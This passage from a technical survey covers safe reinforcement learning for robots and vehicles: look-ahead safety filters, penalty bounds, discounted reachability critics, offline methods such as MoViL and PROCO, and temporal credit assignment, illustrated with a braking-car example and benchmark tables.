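on average over the state variables. Suppose the noise variance is 0.04 and the threshold $\xi$ is 0.5. If the variance between the networks is 0.01, the ratio is 0.8 and the plan may continue. If it is 0.16, the ratio is 0.2 and the filter rejects the plan, even if every predicted state looks safe.

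Frauenknecht and colleagues report that earlier neural-network filters often failed because they ignored this problem. On standard benchmarks, UPSi made exploration substantially safer than those filters did and learned about as well as a method without a filter. The tested version is a simplified form of the one in the proof, and the proof also assumes that the networks have almost no systematic error wherever they agree.

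### Looking ahead during training

Searching for a plan before every action may take too long on a fast-moving robot. Thomas and colleagues therefore look ahead during training instead. Their agent practises in a learned model, where violations carry a penalty, and the trained policy then chooses actions without a search.

They assume that a violation must follow within $H^*$ steps of any irrecoverable state, whatever the agent does. For a braking car with a top speed of 4, $H^*$ is 3. In the modified task, an agent that commits a violation remains in that state for ever and receives a reward of $-C$ on every step. The ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. The penalty is large enough to make every safe action better than every unsafe one if

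$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. At best, the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ from then on. Its discounted return is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}\,(1-\gamma^{H^*})-C\,\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}$$

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever. Even if the agent earns only $r_{\min}$ on every step, its return is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Requiring the first return to be smaller than the second and solving for $C$ gives the bound.

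With rewards from 0 to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the required penalty rises steeply with $H^*$:

| $H^*$ | $\gamma^{H^*}$ | $C$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 |

For $H^*=100$, a hundred rewards of 1 are worth 63.4 after discounting. Each unit of $C$ then subtracts 36.6, so $C$ must exceed 63.4/36.6, or about 1.7. With 500 steps, the penalty comes so late that discounting removes more than 99 percent of it.

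In the proof, $H^*$ starts at the unsafe action, but in the assumption it starts at the irrecoverable state that follows. Strictly, the exponent should be one higher, which raises the first value in the table from 0.11 to 0.12.

The penalty for the can-collecting robot's flat battery depended on every probability in the task. This bound depends only on the range of rewards, the discount factor and $H^*$. But it covers the worst case, so the penalty may be larger than a particular task needs.

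Thomas and colleagues extend the result to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true one, the agent can calculate a lower bound on each action's return by assuming the worst member of the set:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward with the penalty included and $\hat T(s,a)$ is the predicted set. Any action whose lower bound is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ must be safe, because the penalty keeps the return of every unsafe action below that value. Far from the data, the predicted sets may be so large that no action's lower bound reaches this threshold, and the theorem then does not guarantee safety.

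The practical algorithm is called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, or SMBPO. It begins with data from random actions and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for an episode and store the data.
2. Retrain a group of neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and recalculate $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards so far.
3. Start from states that the agent has visited and simulate the policy for $H$ steps in the learned model.
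4. Update the value estimates and the policy with a mixture of 10 percent real and 90 percent simulated data.

Ideally, $H$ is larger than $H^*$, but the designer does not know $H^*$. Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 and used 10, which worked slightly better. They also averaged over the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst one, because the worst case seemed to make exploration too cautious. The theorem therefore does not apply to the algorithm they tested.

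The tests used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Each earned rewards for moving forwards. A violation meant touching the ground with its head for the cheetah, and falling over for the others. Over five runs per task, SMBPO performed as well as or better than four methods that learned without a model, with a fraction of their violations. It also had fewer violations than the same model-based algorithm without a penalty. Raising $C$ reduced violations further but slowed learning, so a large $H^*$ is a disadvantage in practice as well as in theory. SMBPO still caused some violations during training, and it has no mechanism to block a dangerous action that the policy chooses.

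An appendix sketches a similar bound for random dynamics, but under the paper's definitions no penalty satisfies it. Suppose an action counts as unsafe if its risk of a violation is at least 10 percent. A safe action might have a 9.9 percent risk of an immediate violation, and an unsafe one a 10 percent risk of a violation ten steps later. Discounting reduces the later penalty by about a tenth, so the unsafe action looks better, and raising $C$ increases its apparent advantage.

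### Measuring the benefit of each extra step

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, measured what additional steps of look-ahead gain and cost. Their shield estimates the probability that each action is safe from noisy sensor readings and a set of logical rules. It then changes the policy's probabilities in proportion:

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}\;\pi(a\mid s)$$

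Suppose a policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability, and accelerating is safe with probability 0.28 while braking is always safe. The shielded policy accelerates with probability 0.22.

The look-ahead test used a version of Pacman in which the agent collects stars and must avoid ghosts. The ghosts' behaviour is unknown, so the shield assumes they may move to any neighbouring cell. In the two-step version, it also assumes the agent stands still after its first move. Each additional look-ahead step requires sensors that reach one cell further. The table gives returns and violations on scales from 0 to 1.

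| Steps | Sensors | Size of the compiled rules | Evaluation time (s) | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | no result | no result |

Looking ahead two steps instead of one reduced violations by about 21 percent, and looking ahead three steps reduced them by another 12 percent. Each of these extensions multiplied the evaluation time by about eight, and adding a fourth step multiplied it by about forty. If training needs one evaluation for each of its 600,000 steps, the four-step version would take about 190 days. The shield places no condition on the final state, so an agent that avoids the ghosts for three steps may still end up trapped.

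The same paper shows that a short look-ahead can perform badly when momentum matters. In a car-racing task, a conventional shield that rejected unsafe actions led to 18 percent more violations than having no shield, even with perfect sensors. Yang and colleagues explain that the sensors detected grass beside the track but not the car's inertia.

### How far to look ahead

Even with unlimited computing time, a longer horizon can make the check worse. A learned model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so its errors accumulate. As *SkyJEPA* (2026) explains, after the first step the model is making predictions from a state that differs from the true one. If each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, then after $H$ steps the total is at most

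$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\cdots+L^{H-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives nearly the same formula. With a one-step error of 1 centimetre and $L=1.2$, the bound is 7 centimetres after 5 steps, 26 after 10 and almost 2 metres after 20. If $L$ is 0.8, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds 5 centimetres, which is why corrections within a plan help so much.

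An agent that ignores these errors may accept a plan that fails in reality, while one that allows for them may reject harmless actions, as the pendulum agent did with a horizon of five steps. The best horizon therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and how long the system takes to stop or turn.

Newer experiments support an intermediate horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trained a network to estimate risk over a chosen number of future steps in a simulated locomotion task on flat ground. Testing added stronger disturbances and uneven ground. A horizon of 50 steps tended to do worse than moderate horizons, especially under strong disturbances. The paper attributes this to risk estimates that fit the training conditions too closely and become too cautious when conditions change.

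Long plans are also harder to search for. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), two planners tried 512 random action sequences in each round of a navigation task. With a horizon of 20 steps, their returns were close to the 2.34 achieved by a planner that combines sampling with mathematical optimisation. With 30 steps, they fell to 1.59 and 1.22, while the combined planner still achieved 2.26. Only the difference between 1.22 and 2.26 was statistically clear.

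The same paper measured how well a safety check predicts violations when the model is learned. With a horizon of ten steps, a violation followed within ten steps about once in 2,000 steps if the plan had met the safety condition in the model, and about once in 30 if it had not. One of the planners had higher violation rates, at once in 900 and once in 15. Checking plans in a learned model can therefore give useful warnings, though passing the check does not guarantee safety.

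A very short horizon can also stop an agent from finishing its task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that replan at every step and get stuck in loops because the goal lies beyond their horizon. It suggests a longer horizon or occasional random actions to break the loop.

Designers can avoid part of the trade-off by enlarging the terminal safe set, so that shorter plans can reach it. UPSi enlarges the set as the agent collects more data during training. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) reviews several shields that plan a route back to safety. These shields can guarantee safety, but they all need a description of the safe states before they can plan.

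## Learning the safety value when exact computation is too large

An agent can also learn the safety value from experience, without a grid or a model of the dynamics. It uses the state, its constraint value, the action and the next state from each transition to correct a neural network's estimate of the safety value, much as ordinary model-free learning corrects an estimate of the return. A network can handle far more state variables than a grid can, but its estimates are approximate, and designers have to alter the equation before such learning converges reliably.

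### Why the equation needs a discount

The exact equation has other solutions besides the safety value, so repeated updates can settle on a wrong one. Suppose a network starts with a value of 7 for every state. For a car parked three cells from the wall, the constraint value is −3 and the lowest estimate among the next states is 7. The equation takes the larger of the two, so the estimate stays at 7 after every update, even though the car is safe.

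Hans and colleagues had used an undiscounted equation of this kind for their gas turbine in 2008. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\left\{h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\right\}$$

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, the episode ends in the current state and the worst constraint value is $h(s)$. With probability $\gamma$, it continues and the worst value is the larger of $h(s)$ and the best value the agent can still achieve. The equation averages the two cases.

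The discount makes repeated updates converge. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most $D$ in any state. Taking the minimum over actions and then the maximum with $h(s)$ can't increase that difference, and multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces it to at most $\gamma D$. If one of the sets is the correct solution, each update multiplies the other's largest error by at most $\gamma$. An update rule with this property is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and the updates approach it from any starting point. For the parked car with $\gamma=0.9$, the first update lowers the estimate from 7 to 6, and after 22 updates it is within 1 of the correct −3.

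Without the discount, the same argument shows only that the error doesn't grow. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for discounting in a setting with worst-case disturbances.

To choose between actions without a model, the agent needs a value for each action as well as each state. It therefore trains a safety critic $Q_h(s,a)$, moving the estimate after each transition towards

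$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\left\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\right\}$$

Once trained, the critic can assess every available action before the agent takes one.

### The error that discounting brings

The discounted equation has a unique solution, but that solution is not the true safety value. At (5, 4), where the car can no longer stop in time, the best it can do is brake on every step. The learned value is then a weighted average of the constraint values along the way:

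| State | Constraint value | Weight with γ = 0.9 | Weight with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | −5 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| (2, 3) | −2 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| one cell past the wall | 1 | 0.729 | 0.512 |
| **Learned value** | | **+0.05** | **−0.81** |

The true value is 1. The learned value is barely positive with $\gamma=0.9$ and negative with $\gamma=0.8$. At $\gamma=0.8$, a safety filter would therefore classify (5, 4) as safe and let the driver accelerate from (9, 3). The sign is correct only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.895.

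Higher speeds need a higher discount factor because the crash comes later, after more clear road. At (44, 10), the car has 44 cells left and needs 45 to stop. Even $\gamma=0.99$ gives this state a value of −0.62, which has the wrong sign. The sign is correct only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.994.

Discounting never makes a state look less safe than it is, because an average of present and later constraint values can't exceed the worst of them. The exact discounted solution therefore never rejects a recoverable state, but it may accept an irrecoverable one, which is the dangerous kind of mistake for a safety check.

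Designers can reduce the error by raising $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, but this slows learning. Reducing the largest error to a tenth of its initial value takes 22 rounds with $\gamma=0.9$ and about 2,300 with $\gamma=0.999$.

The scale of the constraint values matters too. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, use only two values, one for permitted states and one for violations. They prove that, with a suitable model, every irrecoverable state gets a positive value if $\gamma$ is large enough. How large depends on the delay. If permitted states have a value of −1 and violations a value of 1, a violation that follows after $t$ steps gives a learned value of

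$$-(1-\gamma^t)+\gamma^t=2\gamma^t-1$$

This is positive only if $\gamma^t$ exceeds one half, so $\gamma$ must exceed 0.794 for a delay of 3 steps and 0.993 for a delay of 100. Giving violations a value of 10 instead of 1 lowers the threshold for 100 steps to 0.976.

### A discount that preserves the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the later constraint values themselves instead of averaging them with the present one. They develop the method for reaching a target and explain that avoiding a violation works analogously. With time steps, the equation for avoidance becomes

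$$V(s)=\max\left\{h(s),\ \gamma\min_a V(s')\right\}$$

The agent now looks for the largest of $h(s_0)$, $\gamma h(s_1)$, $\gamma^2 h(s_2)$ and so on. Multiplying a number by a positive factor doesn't change its sign, so a later violation still makes the value positive. For (5, 4) and $\gamma=0.8$, the discounted numbers are −5, −1.6, 0 and 0.51. The largest, 0.51, is positive, which correctly marks the state as irrecoverable.

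El-Hajj and colleagues prove that this rule is also a contraction and that its solution matches the corresponding value in continuous-time reachability analysis. They tested it on a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The boundary their network learned around an obstacle closely matched one computed numerically without discounting.

The method loses the safety margin because, over an unlimited horizon, discounting shrinks negative constraint values towards zero. Every recoverable state therefore has a value of exactly 0, however far it is from danger. Late violations also become hard to detect. With $\gamma=0.9$, a crash that takes the car one cell past the wall after 50 steps has a value of only 0.005, which a small error in the network could hide. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026)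 criticises the method for this reason.

### Learning from several steps at once

Both discounted rules look one step ahead at each update, so the news of a crash travels back along the trajectory one state at a time. Chen and colleagues use a longer piece of the trajectory. Their target for the state at time $t$ is

$$\max\{h(s_t),\,h(s_{t+1}),\,\ldots,\,h(s_{t+n-1}),\,b\}$$

The number of steps $n$ is random and averages $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 100 for $\lambda=0.99$. With probability $\delta^n$, the last term $b$ is the network's own estimate for the state after those steps. Otherwise $b$ is so low that it has no effect on the target.

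This chance of ignoring the estimate replaces the discount. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the average of $\delta^n$, which is about 0.50 when $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are both 0.99. With $\gamma=0.99$, the equation of Fisac and colleagues guarantees only a factor of 0.99. The solution is also more accurate. For a car that brakes constantly from (5, 4), the true value is 1, and the solution is 0.999, compared with 0.90 for Fisac's equation.

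Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They trained the robot to walk, then learned the safety value of that policy from trajectories in which something disturbed the robot. The table compares the method with the discounted one-step rule. Missed danger is the share of states in or leading to a violation that the critic classed as safe. Warning time is how early the first warning came, with 100 percent meaning at the start of the trajectory.

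| Test | Missed danger, λ-Reachability | Missed danger, one-step rule | Warning time, λ-Reachability | Warning time, one-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 0.2% | 49.3% | 100.0% | 22.1% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 6.5% | 59.7% | 97.9% | 21.9% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 6.1% | 60.5% | 99.4% | 22.6% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 20.3% | 45.2% | 80.9% | 62.1% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 30.5% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 13.5% |

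Part of the gap may come from slower learning, since λ-Reachability trained for only 2,000 steps and the one-step rule might catch up with more. On the real robot, the new method still missed a fifth to nearly a third of the dangerous states. On flat ground, a shorter average of two steps did slightly better, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noisy sensors that make distant events hard to predict. They also prove that the exact solution of their equation never exceeds the true value, so it errs in the same dangerous direction as before, but the error vanishes as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

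### Training a policy inside the recoverable set

A policy that only minimises the safety value has no reason to do its job, and a car that follows it may never leave its parking space. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combine safety with reward in one policy. Let $R$ be the recoverable set, $v_\pi(s)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ the worst constraint value that this policy will encounter. The objective is

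$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,v_\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{s\in R\}-V^\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{s\notin R\}\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi(s)\le 0\ \text{ for } s\in R$$

where $s$ is the starting state and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. From a recoverable state, the agent must avoid every violation and earns as much as it can within that limit. From an irrecoverable state it can't meet the limit, so it ignores reward and makes the worst violation as small as possible. At (5, 4), for instance, it would brake.

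Because the agent doesn't know the set $R$ in advance, the algorithm gives each state its own weight $\mu(s)$ and maximises $v_\pi(s)-\mu(s)V^\pi(s)$. A state's weight rises as long as its safety value is positive. In a recoverable state, the policy eventually brings the safety value down to zero or below, and the weight stops rising. In an irrecoverable state, the safety value stays positive, so the weight rises to a preset maximum and the reward has little effect on the objective.

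Yu and colleagues first checked the learned set on a simple system with only a position and a velocity, where it matched a numerical solution. They then had a simulated quadrotor follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted range of heights. The final policy stayed within the range and followed the circle closely wherever it could. A version with a control barrier function was also safe, but the quadrotor only flew horizontally because that version classified too many states as dangerous. The new method caused more violations early in training because it explores up to the edge of the recoverable set.

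The method assumes deterministic dynamics. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) extends it to random dynamics with an algorithm called RESPO, which estimates the probability of future violations. Where the agent can stay safe, RESPO maximises reward while holding the expected cost of violations at zero. Elsewhere, it minimises the discounted sum of violations instead of the worst violation.

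The difference matters when a machine can survive a violation and recover. Suppose an overheated server hall can either stay 3 degrees above its limit forever or spend two steps at 5 degrees above it and then return to normal. Minimising the worst violation favours the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted sums of the violations are 30 and 9.5, so RESPO would choose the second. Under certain assumptions, Ganai, Gong and colleagues guarantee that their agent returns to the recoverable set whenever it can.

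In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) reran both algorithms alongside their own. Their agent uses a safety critic to decide what to optimise. If the critic's value for the state is zero or below, the agent seeks reward among the actions that the critic also accepts. If the value is positive, it looks for actions with a lower safety value. The policy is a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. It can represent two separate good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a policy centred on a single average action might steer between them and hit the obstacle.

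The tests used two simulated robots with a speed limit. An episode's cost is the number of steps above the limit, and an average of up to 25 was acceptable. The CAL method limits only the expected cost. The figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Swimmer, reward | Swimmer, cost | Half-cheetah, reward | Half-cheetah, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 31 ± 7 | 27.9 ± 21.3 | 2,631 ± 107 | 28.3 ± 12.5 |
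| Yu and colleagues | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 | 5,014 ± 3,781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 |
| RESPO | 37 ± 1 | 8.4 ± 1.3 | 2,323 ± 323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 2,754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

On the half-cheetah, two of the five runs of Yu and colleagues' method broke the speed limit on almost every step. So a strict constraint in the objective does not guarantee that the trained policy will obey it. RESPO kept its costs low but trained on ten times as much experience as the other methods. Li and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test might show smaller differences.

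### Critics that estimate the current policy's risk

Many safety critics estimate a probability of failure. Let $c(s')$ be 1 if the next state is a violation and 0 otherwise. The estimated risk of an action is

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,c(s')+(1-c(s'))\,\gamma\,Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\,\big]$$

where the policy $\pi$ chooses the following action $a'$. With $\gamma=1$, this is the probability that the agent ever commits a violation if it takes action $a$ now and then follows $\pi$.

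Srinivasan and colleagues called such a critic a safety Q-function and allowed the agent to take only actions whose estimated risk was below a threshold. Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues proposed in 2021, switches to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk is too high. In the same year, Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced conservative safety critics, which are trained to overestimate risk so that errors are more likely to block a safe action than to allow a dangerous one.

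Discounting makes these critics underestimate the risk of distant crashes, just as it weakens a limit on expected cost.

The dependence on $\pi$ causes the opposite problem, because a policy can crash from a recoverable state. A car that brakes only within three cells of the wall crashes from (6, 4), although it could still have stopped. A critic for that policy therefore assigns a risk of 100 percent to accelerating from (10, 3) to (6, 4). The problem is worse for an agent that explores at random, because it will eventually drive into the wall from any starting state. Without discounting, every action then has a risk of 100 percent, and the critic can't be used to choose between them.

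*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) addresses this by training the critic together with a recovery policy that makes the agent as safe as possible. The critic then estimates how safe the agent could be in a state, regardless of what its task policy would do there. The critic rejects an action only if that action leads to a dead end (an irrecoverable state), so the agent can explore much more of the recoverable set.

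The more permissive critic is appropriate only if the recovery policy takes over when necessary. If the car accelerates to (6, 4) and its task policy stays in control, it crashes, as the stricter critic predicted. Designers without a reliable recovery policy therefore have good reason to estimate the risk of the policy that will actually act.

### Learning from recordings and images

All these critics need training data that includes dangerous situations. If the agent can't safely collect that data itself, designers can use recordings of earlier behaviour, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

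Wang and Zhang apply backward induction to such recordings with a method called MoViL, which starts with all permitted states. In each round, a neural network learns which states have recorded transitions that lead into the previous round's set without a violation. The other states are dropped, and the procedure stops when the set hardly changes. Each network learns from labels of 0 and 1, so the difference between kept and dropped states doesn't shrink as the horizon grows, as it does with discounted values.

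The method also removes a state from the set if the recordings contain too few safe ways to continue from it. If no recording shows the car braking at (6, 4), the method would remove that state even though the car could still stop. To avoid some of these errors, MoViL keeps a recorded state in the set for as many rounds as the recording continues without a violation.

Wang and Zhang tested the method on a Dubins car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. MoViL and FISOR, an earlier offline method that uses the discounted equation, each learned from 200,000 recorded transitions. El-Hajj and colleagues' method had access to the car's exact dynamics. Overlap measures how closely the learned set of safe states matches a numerical solution.

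| Method | Overlap | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL had the best overlap and the shortest training time, but it also classed more unsafe states as safe than any other method. FISOR never classed an unsafe state as safe, but it was too cautious. The discount can't explain FISOR's caution, because on its own it makes the learned value too low. A more likely cause is that FISOR has to estimate the safest action from the recordings, which may not contain it.

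For control tasks, MoViL combines its safety estimate with a policy that imitates good recorded trajectories. If the policy's action fails the safety check, the agent compares ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. MoViL met the cost limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. Its average cost was 4 percent of the limit on the robot tasks and 3 percent on the driving tasks, compared with 17 and 38 percent for FISOR. Its average reward was also higher than FISOR's on both groups. Some violations still occurred, since the costs were not zero.

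Recordings from careful operators may contain no violations. Xue and colleagues describe robots whose supervisors stop them just before a collision. The last recorded state breaks no rule, so a learner trained only on such data may classify that state as safe. In the braking example, the recording would end with the car at (5, 4), just before an emergency barrier stops it.

Their method, PROCO, supplies the missing violations in three steps:

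1. A language model turns a written description of the safety rule into a program that recognises violations. The program also marks states close to a violation as unsafe.
2. Several neural networks learn the dynamics from the recordings.
3. The agent simulates what could have happened after the recorded states, keeps the simulated trajectories that contain a violation, and trains the safety critic on them together with the recordings.

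Because a violation is defined broadly, the simulation reaches one in fewer steps, and prediction errors have less time to accumulate. If up to 100 real examples of violations are available, PROCO checks that the program recognises all of them. It also checks that the program doesn't mark too many recorded safe states as unsafe. Xue and colleagues report that PROCO improved the safety performance of existing offline methods by more than 400 percent on data without violations.

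A robot with cameras doesn't observe its state directly. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) learn a discounted safety value from colour and depth images and joint measurements. They also include the speed of each part of the arm, because a single image doesn't show how fast the robot is moving. A hand movement that is safe for one arm may drive another arm's elbow into an obstacle, so they use one critic for several types of robot. In simulations with five two-armed robots and five tasks, they trained the critic and its safe policy on four robots and tested them on the fifth. The resulting safety filter reduced the fifth robot's collision rate, and training on four robots worked better than training on one.

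### Which guarantees survive approximation

The convergence proofs assume that the agent updates the value of each state exactly. A neural network can't do this, because adjusting it to fit one state also changes its estimates for others. El-Hajj and colleagues point out that fitting a network may therefore destroy the contraction that the proofs rely on, and they leave open whether their learning procedure converges. Yu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, but only with finitely many states and actions and under other idealised conditions. Even then, the resulting policy is only guaranteed to be locally optimal, and the proof doesn't show that the agent is safe during training.

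A weaker guarantee remains for a network that has finished training. Suppose its values satisfy a discounted equation to within $r$ in every state. Because the equation is a contraction, the values differ from the exact discounted solution by at most

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $r=0.01$, the error could be as large as 1. For the car, that is one cell, enough to confuse (5, 4) with (6, 4). Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9 reduces the bound to 0.1 but moves the discounted solution further from the true safety value. The designer would also have to verify $r$ in every state, including states no trajectory has visited.

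A safety margin can compensate for the critic's error if the designer knows how large that error can be. Li and colleagues prove that if the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action the agent checks, it is enough to accept only values of $-\varepsilon$ or below. For example, if the error is at most 0.5, the car at (5, 4) has an estimate of at least 0.5 and fails the check. The car at (7, 4) has a true value of −1, so its estimate is at most −0.5 and it passes. The car at (6, 4) may fail although it could still stop. Li and colleagues assume the error limit without establishing it, and their experiments used a threshold of zero. The theorem behind MoViL also assumes limits on the error in every round, and it assumes deterministic dynamics.

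A critic with the wrong threshold may still rank actions correctly. With $\gamma=0.8$, the discounted values of the states reached from (9, 3) by braking, keeping speed and accelerating are −6.2, −3.8 and −0.8. These values correctly rank braking as the safest action and accelerating as the most dangerous. But all three are below zero, so a filter with a threshold of zero would let the driver accelerate and never use the ranking.

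## Why risk must be assigned before acting, and how this differs from credit assignment

A safety critic can compare actions before the agent takes one, but many critics learn from violations that have already happened. These critics rely on credit assignment, which traces an outcome back to the actions that led to it. An agent that must avoid even its first violation needs a risk estimate that doesn't depend on its own past violations.

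### Passing an outcome back to earlier actions

Computer scientists have discussed credit assignment since the early 1960s, often using chess as the example. A game takes dozens of moves but has a single result, so a program that loses must work out which moves caused the loss. Penalizing every move equally would count against the good moves as much as the bad ones. As Barto explains, feedback generally reflects everything the system has done so far, and actions can have delayed as well as immediate consequences. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem, the subject of Sutton's (1984) doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*.

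Conventional prediction methods compare each prediction with the final outcome. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduced methods that compare each prediction with the next one instead. If the estimate falls from one step to the next, the agent lowers the earlier estimate straight away. The model-free value update described at the start is the simplest method of this kind.

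Suppose a driver repeatedly accelerates from (9, 3) and then brakes until the car crashes. A crash earns a reward of −1 and every other step earns 0. There is no discounting, all estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The first four columns of numbers show the estimates after each run.

| State | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 1 with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
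| (9, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.36 |
| (5, 4) | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.69 | −0.45 |
| (0, 2) | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.88 | −0.94 | −0.50 |

The crash affects one more state on each run, so the estimate for (9, 3) doesn't change until the fourth. Eligibility traces speed this up. The agent keeps a number $e(s)$ for each state that records how recently it was there. At every step it multiplies all these numbers by $\gamma\lambda$, adds 1 to the number for the current state, and then updates every state at once:

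$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\,\delta_t\,e_t(s),\qquad \delta_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(S_t)$$

The last column of the table uses $\lambda=0.9$. When the car crashes, the traces are 1 for (0, 2), 0.9 for (2, 3), 0.81 for (5, 4) and 0.73 for (9, 3), so a single crash lowers all four estimates.

Both methods initially put most of the blame on (0, 2), where the driver could no longer do anything. The only mistake was accelerating at (9, 3), which receives the least blame. If the driver never tries anything else, all four estimates eventually approach −1, including the one for (9, 3), from which the car could have stopped. To find the mistake, the learner also needs experience of braking or keeping speed at (9, 3).

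### The case for estimating risk in advance

The argument for assigning risk before acting has three premises:

1. Some violations are unacceptable even once.
2. An action can commit the agent to such a violation.
3. The agent observes the action's outcome only after the commitment.

If all three are true, a check that rejects the action in time must rely on something other than that action's outcome. In the braking example, the crash shows that accelerating was a mistake, but the car has been unable to stop since (5, 4).

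In many tasks, a single violation is acceptable. In a simulator, a car can hit the wall a million times. In a laboratory, someone can put back a block that a robot arm has dropped and start the task again. The can-collecting robot gets a penalty for a flat battery and carries on. In these cases, learning from violations is reasonable and often simpler. But a policy trained in a simulator eventually has to control a real machine, where a single violation may be unacceptable. Damage can also be reversible only up to a point. For example, a server may survive ten minutes of overheating but not an hour.

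Whether an action commits the agent to a violation depends on who else can intervene. The car at (5, 4) can't avoid a violation on its own, but an emergency barrier could still stop it. If designers rely on a barrier or a human supervisor, they should count the barrier's or supervisor's actions among those available to the system. Some states that were irrecoverable for the car alone then become recoverable. The last chance to act comes later, but the supervisor still has to recognise the danger before that chance passes.

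A near miss can show that a state is irrecoverable before anyone crashes from it. If a car brakes from (6, 4) and stops right at the wall, then stopping from speed 4 takes six cells, so (5, 4) is irrecoverable. This evidence comes from a different state, so it applies to (5, 4) only if the brakes work equally well everywhere on the road. Near misses are therefore consistent with the claim that evidence arrives too late, and are one of the other sources of evidence that the argument calls for. A trial in a simulator is another, since it shows the outcome of a copy of the action. Without an assumption about the brakes, a learner might even wrongly conclude from the near miss that driving fast towards a wall is harmless.

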